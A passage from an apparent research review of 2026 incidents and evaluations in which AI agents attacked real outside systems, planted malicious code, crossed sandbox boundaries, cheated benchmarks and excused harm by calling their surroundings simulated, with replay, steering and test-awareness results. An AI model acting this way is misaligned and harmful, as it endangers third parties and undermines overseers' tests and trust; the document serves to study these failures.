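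| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to the overall rate of contact. Anthropic had expected this because the model already believed the company was real. Evidence that the model had no permission cut the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition cut it to zero. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition. If that is the right number, chance is very unlikely to explain the drop to 23%.

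Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. Similarly, the early version of Opus 4.6 never asked about authorisation in its reasoning. It also never called the environment simulated, but it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. Anthropic has not run resampling experiments on that incident.

### From operational failure to misalignment

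In July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which the September assessment calls biased reasoning and recklessness.

Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. The main evidence for it is that Mythos 5 and the internal research model interpreted what they found during the run differently from fresh copies given the same information. Recklessness means tending to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. The best evidence for it is that Mythos 5 continued when it acknowledged that its target might be real, and that Opus 4.7 attacked a company it described as real without checking whether it was allowed to.

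The July account was based on what the models wrote, and the experiments show why that was a mistake. Mythos 5's statements about reality changed a great deal with the evidence, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was conclusive. The account was still partly right, because the incidents would not have happened without the configuration error, and clear statements about reality or permission did change the models' actions.

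"Biased reasoning" and "recklessness" also describe behaviour more than they explain it. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, or that any of the agents had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### AISI's replay of its own incident

In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and described the maintainer as a "persona". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the run just before the agent submitted the code. They edited the summary that compaction produces, removing its misleading references to personas and simulation and adding up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with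 no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 then had 50 turns to continue, with simulated tool results.

The researchers also asked the model directly about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, it said more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation for an attack as continuing. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

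This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that a single unambiguous line was enough to stop the original plan. The difference may come from where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, while AISI's clarifications were in a long summary and the agent had up to 50 turns to drift away from them. Anthropic's scope reminders lost much of their effect after one turn. The two experiments also differed in the incidents used and the actions counted, so other explanations are possible.

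Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a conflict between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Both results support the argument that a model's answers are a poor guide to what it does as an agent.

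The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification that models gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In the most common one, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted target because the project had a CLAUDE.md file, which contains instructions for Claude. But human programmers who use Claude often keep such a file. In another, the model argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

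Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models. All of its justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had simply been bad at judging evidence, it should have made some mistakes in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues think its training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. AISI and Anthropic shared findings during the investigation, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared at the same time as AISI's report.

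### Rebuilding the scenarios

A replay starts from a transcript of one model's decisions, so it is a poor test of what a different model would do. When Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 transcript at the point where the model committed to the action, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But on the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. In both cases, the newer models started in a situation they might never have got into themselves, and they took only one turn.

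Anthropic therefore built scenarios that start from the beginning, using an internal version of the automated auditor Petri. In one, a faulty capture-the-flag task has no solution within its stated scope, and the agent can reach a simulated internet. Anthropic counted runs in which the agent took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In a second set, agents do ordinary software and data work that they cannot finish without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox.

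AISI built a similar evaluation with 100 simulated hacking exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary, Anthropic | Attempt to deliver malicious code, AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Not in this test |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | Not in this test |
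| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Not in this test |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | Not in this test |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 stands out in both hacking evaluations, which two organisations ran separately, so its behaviour in the accidents was unlikely to be a fluke of one faulty exercise. It was less unusual in the sandbox scenarios, where Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate. These scenarios also show that agents cross boundaries in ordinary technical work, not only when their job is to hack.

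Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had very different results in the two hacking evaluations. About a third of their runs in Anthropic's exercise included a severely harmful action, but they almost never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's. Some of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Opus 4.8, for example, created a fake identity in 27% of its AISI runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. Anthropic's auditor also tried to draw out misbehaviour, which the company says probably raised the rates it measured.

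AISI also tested OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring than it looks, because when it did not go through with an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as difficulty creating an account. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

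### A simplified version of the OpenAI case

Anthropic also reconstructed parts of the incident in which OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems. The agent gets a capture-the-flag task that it cannot complete honestly. The instructions say it is in a cyber evaluation and that exploiting an unrelated weakness does not count. It can still reach the flag by taking over a simulated package manager, uploading a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face and using a leaked password-like token to read private data. Anthropic kept each step easy so the test would measure willingness rather than skill.

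None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Opus 4.8 attacked it in 38% of runs (error bar roughly 26% to 52%). Anthropic had deliberately trained this variant in environments with flawed grading that it could exploit for reward. The ordinary Opus 4.8 never attacked, so the extra training is the most likely cause of the difference.

This is evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more willing to attack outsiders. It doesn't show that OpenAI's models acted for the same reason, since all the models in the test were Anthropic's and the scenario was much simpler than the real incident. The production models' clean results also apply only to this set-up. Mythos 5 attacked nobody here but took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs in the other hacking exercise.

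### When the model is right about the simulation

A model that calls the internet simulated is right in a reconstruction, although Mythos 5 was wrong to say so in the original incident. In every run of Anthropic's hacking exercise that included a severely harmful action, Mythos 5 had called at least part of the situation fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but wrote that the people it met were bots or actors.

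One explanation is that the model correctly noticed that it was in a simulation, where nobody could get hurt, and would have behaved better otherwise. The other is that it calls its surroundings simulated whenever doing so lets it finish the task, as it did in the real incidents. The reconstruction alone cannot show which is right, because the transcript would be the same in either case.

For Mythos 5, the accidents and replays favour the second explanation, that it was making an excuse. The choice is harder for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which were not involved in any of Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic suggests that their harmful actions may be partly due to flaws in the simulation, such as messages from supposed humans that read as if a language model had written them. In that case, the models were justified in concluding that they were in a simulation. But Anthropic also thinks they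 may have been making the same kind of excuse as Mythos 5.

A low rate of misbehavior is also ambiguous, because newer Claude models more often suspected that AISI was testing their alignment and may have behaved well for that reason.

AISI's results suggest that correctly recognizing a simulation is only part of the explanation. In its 100 exercises, the models other than GPT-6 Astra wrote more often that internet services were real than that they were simulated, although many runs contained both statements. Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate is especially hard to interpret.

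Training may encourage models to assume they are in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so a model that assumes this during training is usually right. In one training task, Mythos 5 bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card after reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. It used such reasoning to justify reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025% of its training runs.

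Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model writes that it is in a simulation. They point out that models have written this when it was false, and that OpenAI found signs of such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal use. The recommendation makes sense for deciding whether a model has a problem that needs fixing, but the 82% still isn't an estimate of how often the model would attack real people.

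### What the tests before release had missed

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. It also reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. But in September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

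The tests also failed to show the full effect of a decision about training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on impossible tasks where it earned a reward only for accepting failure and not trying to get around the obstacle. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

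Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training a wider range of such exercises. This copy scored about 2.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Mythos 5 would not have stood out even on this measure, which Anthropic developed after the accidents. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored slightly worse, at roughly 4.5 to 4.7, yet took severely harmful actions in the rebuilt hacking exercise about a quarter to a half as often. Biased reasoning alone therefore does not explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse. Anthropic has not found a single root cause, though it suspects that exploiting flawed rewards in training is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox.

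Anthropic now includes the rebuilt scenarios in its standard pre-release tests. They should catch a model that repeats the accidents of 2026, but Anthropic expects its tests to still have other gaps. It is also adding more impossible tasks and settings with several agents.

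## Whether agents behave differently when they think they are being tested

The rebuilt hacking exercises did not show how much of the agents' conduct, good or bad, came from recognising a simulation. That depends on whether a model can tell a test from real use, whether it says so unprompted, and whether it acts differently as a result. These are separate questions, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still act as it otherwise would have.

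### Telling tests from real use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score in the 2025 study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. A simple human baseline in the 2025 study scored higher overall, at 0.92.

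*EvalDetectBench* repeats the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, including tests from recent system cards. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The two studies used different transcripts, so the rise from 0.83 in the earlier study to 0.89 may not mean that models improved. Within the new study, the latest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's earlier ones, which is better evidence of improvement.

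Whether a model labels a transcript as a test also depends on how the researchers word the question. When they asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motive behind an interaction, it labelled at most 5% of the transcripts from two well-known benchmarks as tests. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it labelled more than 89% as tests. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can consist of genuine work tasks, but they make it hard to say flatly that a model "knows" it is in a test.

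Writing style also affects how realistic a transcript seems to models. In one comparison, all the models rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. A study that takes its tests from one model and its real conversations from another may therefore partly measure whether models can tell the two writers apart.

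Asking a model directly whether it is being tested should give an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one while working on a task. This assumes the model answers honestly, which neither study checked.

### How often models mention it unprompted

Two Claude models from 2025, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, wrote during tests that they were being tested. Haiku 4.5 did this so often that Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail-style tests of the model. Anthropic reported that such remarks became four times as common in Sonnet 4.5 during training.

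Anthropic has also looked for signs of test awareness in later models' internal activations. The most recent figures are in *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarizes Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, and in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

| Model | Tests | What the testers counted | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo Research's tests for scheming | Written remarks | Up to a third |
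| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's, during training | Written remarks | 20%, rising to 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI's research-assistant scenarios | Written remarks | 26.5% without reasoning, 36.3% with it |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | AISI's research-assistant scenarios | Written remarks | 12.7% without reasoning, 17.1% with it |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavioural tests | Internal signs | About 29% |
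| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal signs tied to a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal signs tied to a choice | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal signs tied to a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal signs tied to a choice | 43% |

Sonnet 4.5 appears twice with very different rates, so each rate applies to a model in a particular set of scenarios. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models for cheating and found that they almost never wrote about being tested. Changes in a model's style can also affect the rate. Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals in a new way.

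A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that write no reasoning before they answer mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if unaware of them. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes significant rates of test awareness, which the model did not always state.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the gap between internal signs of test awareness and written remarks about it in open models, including versions of Olmo saved at each stage of training. The internal signal was present before any training as an assistant, grew when the models learned from example answers, and then levelled off. But artificially strengthening or weakening the signal had a larger effect at each later stage. Two models with equally strong signals may therefore differ in how much the signal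 affects what they do.

The 43% for Mythos 5.2 counts only transcripts in which a judge model decided that the internal signs connect to a concrete choice. Nobody has shown that the agent would have chosen differently without those signs, so the figure does not establish that its behaviour changed. As cheema points out, the system card has almost no information on whether test awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

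### Changing the belief and watching the behaviour

To measure the effect, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. They have done this by adding statements to the prompt, editing the evidence the model sees, writing the start of its reasoning, and strengthening or weakening a chosen pattern in its internal activations ("steering").

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
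|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Suppressed internal signs of recognising a test | Blackmail rose from 0% to about 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Added a line calling the task a benchmark | Cheating went from 57% to 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Added the same line | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that its target was real | Remarks that it might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but attacks stayed near 45% |
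| Anthropic's internal research model | Wrote the start of its reasoning | It backed off in 0% of replays if told the internet was simulated, 14% after a neutral opening and 100% if told it was real |

The Fable results come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The added line described the environment as "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The comparison used only one environment, which was designed to tempt agents to cheat, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, the fall from 34% to 7% is large, and Fable 5.1 showed no similar fall in the same environment.

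Fable 5.2 also looked more honest than Opus 5.5 on the rest of the benchmark, cheating in about 10% of runs compared with about 30%. But it cheated on a flawed coding task that was not built as a trap. The post tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5, and behaves better mainly where the trap is recognisable. If that is right, its low score on such traps is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

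Telling a model that it is being tested can also change more than its belief about the test. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how a model's own values bias its answers. In its Donation Bet experiment, a note saying that the prompt was designed to test the model's behaviour greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tried. The note may have worked partly as a hint to be careful. A pair of prompts in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) has the same problem. In one, the model is told that it is being evaluated and should "follow all safety guidelines". In the other, it is told that it is in normal use and should respond naturally. A difference in behaviour between the two could come from the safety instruction rather than from the belief.

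Steering avoids that confusion because it doesn't change the prompt. In Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing test awareness made the model somewhat more willing to go along with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on other tests. In Mythos Preview, suppressing test awareness also increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception.

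Anthropic offers two readings of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may refuse misuse less often in real use than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it detects suspicious requests, in which case it would run the same check on a real criminal's message and refuse that too. Mowshowitz suggests the second reading should not be hard to test. One way would be to compare the internal signal on real misuse attempts with the signal on staged ones. If the signal is equally strong in both, the second reading is probably right.

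In Opus 4.6, steering reduced the model's written remarks about testing but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. Because some of the awareness the researchers meant to remove was still there, the measured effects may be too small. Steering can also disturb the model's other computations, which could bias the results in either direction.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models, especially larger ones, were more deceptive when prompts looked like a benchmark than when they looked natural. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model sometimes worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and used that knowledge to cheat by decrypting the answers.

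### When the agent is right or wrong about the test

Whether test awareness distorts a result depends on what the situation is and on how the agent treats it.

| | Agent treats it as real | Agent treats it as simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Situation is real | No mistake about the situation. This is the behaviour that testers want to predict | The agent may do real harm because it acts as if nobody can get hurt |
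| Situation is simulated | The test works as intended, to the extent that the scenario resembles real use | Good conduct staged for the test makes the result too reassuring. Harm done because nothing seems real makes it too alarming |

Suppose that the parcel company's agent, which has to report 95% on-time deliveries, would falsify records in 20% of real cases. In the test, it takes half of the runs to be simulated and the other half to be real. If it falsifies records in only 2% of the runs it thinks are simulated, because someone may be watching, the measured rate will be 11%. If it instead falsifies records in 50% of them, because it reasons that the customers are invented, the measured rate will be 35%. If some scenarios in a collection produce the first error and others the second, the errors can cancel out, and the average may be close to the true rate by accident.

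Discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test would not fix this, because unspoken awareness would remain in the other runs. The agent may also be more likely to mention a test when the temptation is strong, so the remaining runs would have the least temptation.

The top right cell is the most dangerous, and an agent can end up there through ordinary mistakes. A model with an AUROC of about 0.88 might recognise 80% of tests and wrongly flag 20% of real conversations. If one interaction in 1,000 is a test, then out of 10,000 interactions it would flag 8 of the 10 tests and 1,998 of the 9,990 real conversations. More than 99% of its suspicions would be wrong. These numbers would hold only if the model always considered whether it was being tested, which it doesn't, but they show why an agent should not relax its standards when something looks like a test. Mythos 5 relaxed its standards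 in this way when it published its malicious package on the real internet.

Agents can also behave badly when they correctly believe a situation is real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company and attacked it anyway. This failure is unrelated to test awareness, and would be just as visible in a test that the agent believed was real.

### Two findings that point in opposite directions

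In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 sent the threat in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was a test. In Anthropic's 2026 hacking exercise, by contrast, severe harm occurred only in runs where the model had written that something was fake.

A difference between the tasks explains much of this. In the blackmail story, the agent has a reason to make a threat only if the shutdown is real. An agent that recognises the story as fiction can also easily see that the researchers are watching for blackmail. In the hacking exercise, the agent has to find the flag whether or not the network is simulated, and calling the network simulated removes the main objection to attacking it.

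An agent that thinks it is being tested may therefore believe that someone is judging its conduct, which discourages misconduct, or that nobody can get hurt, which makes misconduct seem harmless. For example, Fable 5.2 cheated less when it was told that the benchmark measured behaviour. By contrast, when Anthropic inserted a statement into the research model's reasoning that the internet was simulated, the model never backed off. The distinction also fits AISI's hacking exercises, where newer Claude models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested and rarely attacked anyone.

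Training could also matter, since the models in the hacking exercise are newer than Opus 4, which dates from 2025. In one group of simulated computer tasks, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real in 0.65% of runs early in training and 0.14% late in training. The rate should have risen if training in simulated environments had rewarded misconduct justified this way. Opus 5 had a slightly higher late rate, 0.21%, but took severely harmful actions in the hacking exercise less than half as often as Mythos 5.

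Training may still be part of the cause, because a habit can form early and then fade only partly. But a general change between 2025 and 2026 can't be the whole explanation, since recent models show both patterns. Fable 5.2 cheats less when told about a benchmark, while Mythos 5, released earlier the same year, did harm after writing that its surroundings were fake.

The third possibility is that the stated belief is an excuse. The replays support this for Mythos 5, which attacked about as often when the evidence changed. When Anthropic showed the internal research model only clear signs of a real internet, it never attacked the original targets, but in every replay it looked for other targets that might be simulated. Its view of the situation affected what it attacked, but the unfinished task seems to have driven its search for a permissible target.

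The blackmail results are harder to explain as excuse-making. An agent looking for an excuse to send the threat should have written that the situation was a test, yet blackmail was least common in the runs where the agent wrote this. An agent already set on blackmail might have written that the situation was real because its plan made sense only in a real company, but that explanation again depends on the task.

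The researchers also obtained the statements differently, since they asked the model about the blackmail scenario, but in the hacking exercise it raised the subject itself. Some of the link between harm and talk of simulation could arise because an agent that never considers attacking anyone has less need to discuss whether the victims exist. This is unlikely to explain the whole link, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 sometimes concluded that they were in a simulation and did no severe harm. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to do serious damage when they did.

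The difference in tasks best explains why the two findings point in opposite directions, and excuse-making probably accounts for much of Mythos 5's conduct. Researchers could check this with a fairly simple experiment, running the same models in both scenarios and adding a note that says either that the test measures the agent's conduct or that every person and company in it is invented. If this explanation is right, the first note should reduce harm in both scenarios. The second should increase harm in the hacking exercise but reduce it in the blackmail story, where it removes the motive.

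### Making tests harder to recognise

AISI's imitation of Claude Code provides the best evidence that a more realistic environment helps. Souly and colleagues studied the requests that Claude Code sends and copied its tools and context management. They then used the imitation to run ordinary tasks taken from their staff's own use of Claude Code. When shown a real transcript and an imitation side by side, most models picked out the imitation less than 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, and the best model did so 62% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 also judged the new transcripts, 74% of the time, to be less test-like than those from the original version of Petri.

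The improvement did not fully carry over to the sabotage scenarios. Even with the better software, models still found these more test-like than real use because of the task itself. Few real users ask an agent to help make its successor less inclined to preserve itself.

Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion may not weaken a result much. If an agent would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, the test still shows what it would do there. This defence is reasonable if the task occurs in real use and looks just as odd there, but it fails for a contrived scenario that would never arise at a company.

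Some agents seem to have missed the temptation after the update that made Petri more realistic. A fall in test awareness is therefore not enough to show that a test has improved, and testers also need to check that the agent reached the decision they meant to study.

Practical concerns also limit how realistic a test can be. In the joint government exercise, Seah and colleagues accepted less realistic tools, partly to avoid unintended effects on the outside world.

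To replay a real case, researchers remove the last part of a real conversation and let a new model continue from there. *EvalDetectBench* found that this did not remove the traces of the original model. The original model accounted for between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation in ratings across all the lengths of replaced text tried, and its share stayed similar even when the last nine messages were replaced. The paper recommends using conversations from the same family of models wherever possible, which for a new model means conversations from its predecessors.

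Replays of the 2026 incidents had real tool results up to the restart, which a simulated network can't provide. But they can't show how often an agent would reach that point on its own.

Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods makes a test predict real behaviour more accurately, which is harder to show than a drop in suspicion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Until there are better methods, developers could at least measure how much test awareness matters by running the same scenario with and without a cue about testing and publishing both rates.

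Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In the only available comparison, Fable 5.1's cheating rates under the two conditions were 57% and 53%. It was more consistent than Fable 5.2, although it cheated more under both conditions. A tester who saw only one of Fable 5.1's rates would have had a fairly accurate idea of the other.

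## What the results can say about behaviour in real use

People cite forbidden-task tests to support four claims: that a behaviour can occur, that it occurs at a certain rate, that one model is safer than another, and that a model is safe to deploy. A single result can be enough to establish the first claim but provide very little evidence about the last.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is usually missing |
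|---|---|---|
| This behaviour can occur | One transcript that people have checked, with a clear rule and a real chance to break it | Proof that the researcher did not steer the agent into it |
| It occurs at this rate | Runs from a representative sample of situations, and scoring with known error rates | How often each situation arises in use |
| Model A is safer than model B | Both models in the same situations, weighted by how often each arises | The weights, and the situations in which model A does worse |
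| This model is safe to deploy | Rates for every serious harm with the real safeguards on, and an agreed limit | Rare harms, new uses, and harms that nobody thought to test |

Kirgis and colleagues note that a safety analysis may need only a few confirmed incidents. Their example is a search for coding agents that delete databases. Deletions are rare and people can check each one by hand, so the tester should worry mainly about cases the search misses. Estimating a rate is harder, because every missed case and every false alarm changes the estimate.

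### How often the situation arises

The rate of harm in ordinary use depends on how often agents meet a dangerous situation as well as on what they do in it:

expected harm rate in use = sum over situations of (how often the situation arises × how often the agent does harm in it)

A test estimates the second factor for the situations that its authors chose. It rarely estimates the first.

Suppose an agent does harm in 30% of runs when its goal conflicts with its operator's, and such a conflict arises once in 100,000 sessions. The conflict then causes 3 harms per million sessions. If it arises once in 10,000 sessions instead, the rate is 30 per million, and if it arises once in a million, the rate is 0.3 per million. Misjudging how often the conflict arises by a factor of ten therefore makes the estimated rate of harm wrong by the same factor.

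The statistical error that testers usually report is small by comparison. With 300 independent runs, the 30% would be accurate to within about five percentage points, so the estimate would range from 2.5 to 3.5 per million. Even a rough count of how often real agents face such conflicts would improve the estimate far more than further runs of the same scenario, which would hardly help.

Ordinary situations can also lead to more harm in total than dramatic ones. Suppose that the same agent gets stuck on an ordinary task once in 100 sessions and does harm in 0.1% of those cases. That adds 10 harms per million sessions, over three times as many as the conflict. A test with 300 runs in which the agent gets stuck would find no harm about three times in four.

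Researchers can also separate the two factors within a test. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) recorded whether planted hazards reached the agent. In 33,814 runs with a planted instruction, the agent received its text 53.4% of the time. Agents misbehaved in 20.4% of the runs in which they received the text and 0.2% of the others, or about 11% overall. The 20.4% is the better guide to how agents respond to such an instruction, because the 11% also reflects how easily they come across it in that environment.

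Some testers have tried to choose more typical situations. *AM-Bench*, for example, takes its industries from Anthropic's research on where people already use AI at scale. This makes the settings more plausible, but it doesn't show how often the tested situations arise. Many companies may use agents in finance, but those agents may rarely read that they are about to be replaced.

How often an agent meets a given situation also changes. Attackers look for situations in which an agent is weak, so those situations can become more common. A more capable agent may also get longer tasks and wider access, and so meet conflicts that its predecessor never did.

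The second factor can also be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that agents' suspicion that they were in a simulation or a test could have skewed the results in either direction.

### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues question whether research on scheming has measured models' tendencies at all, drawing a lesson from attempts to teach apes sign language. They work at AISI, which runs such tests itself.

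A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected examples like this without working out how often an impressive combination would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to hold conversations with a chimpanzee called Nim, eventually recorded and counted everything Nim signed. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and only repeated a request for an orange. Terrace also found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

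Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has little theory behind it, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. As an example of an anecdote, they cite the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and deceived him into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. A researcher had suggested the hiring site to the model and did the browsing for it.

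The Palisade chess study illustrates the problem with controls. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 tried to rewrite the board, but the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these may just have been bad moves.

The most interesting objection is the theoretical one, that the alarming part of a result may come from the test's cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver when it reads that another is better, and nobody would be alarmed. A model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut down faces much the same contradiction, but its wavering looks like resistance to human control. Researchers could check whether the story makes the difference by running the same conflict with a harmless one.

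Summerfield and colleagues conclude that contrived scenarios show that models can behave harmfully, but reveal little about how inclined models are to do so or how common such behaviour is in the world. They argue for demanding better evidence because the risk is serious.

Researchers who run scenario tests accept much of this. They agree that controls are essential for measuring propensity, since a model will show almost any propensity if instructed to. But they say some of the criticised work was red teaming, which instead tries to disprove a universal claim, such as that a model always follows its developer's rules. One counterexample is enough to do that, without a control. They add that the 2025 blackmail study was openly presented as a stress test, not as a picture of normal use.

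The two sides disagree more sharply about language. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose behaviour as a gangster on stage does not predict how the actor behaves elsewhere. The testers reply that users mostly deal with one character, the default assistant, so that character's tendencies matter for safety even if the model could play many others. They also argue that nobody can define deception without mentioning beliefs, because deceiving people means making them believe something the deceiver does not.

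Both sides accept the first of the four claims, that a scenario can prove that a behaviour is possible. Experiments can partly settle the disagreement about characters. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name, which suggests that the character affects the result. A test that uses the product's own name and instructions should therefore be a better guide to how the product behaves.

### Asking a model what it would do

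Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to questions don't predict its actions. If they did, testers could avoid building scenarios. A safety questionnaire assumes that the model's answers match what it does once a scaffold gives it tools, and that its behaviour in the situations described carries over to different ones. The paper concentrates on the first assumption.

A model answering a questionnaire is in a different situation from the same model working as an agent. Its input is short and states the important facts outright. It usually picks from a few listed options, while an agent can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless. It answers once, never sees the consequences, and lacks the planning prompts and memory that a scaffold adds.

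Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also point out that models often change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. If a model predicts that it would copy itself when asked one way, and that it would not when asked another way, at least one of those predictions is wrong.

The best evidence in the paper comes from studies, including *AgentHarm*, in which models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat carried them out as agents. Some of the other cited studies are less relevant because they show that tools make models more accurate, which concerns ability rather than conduct. The paper calls the evidence preliminary and accepts that a well-designed questionnaire may work for risks that arise only in chat. AISI's later replays of its 2026 incident support the paper's argument.

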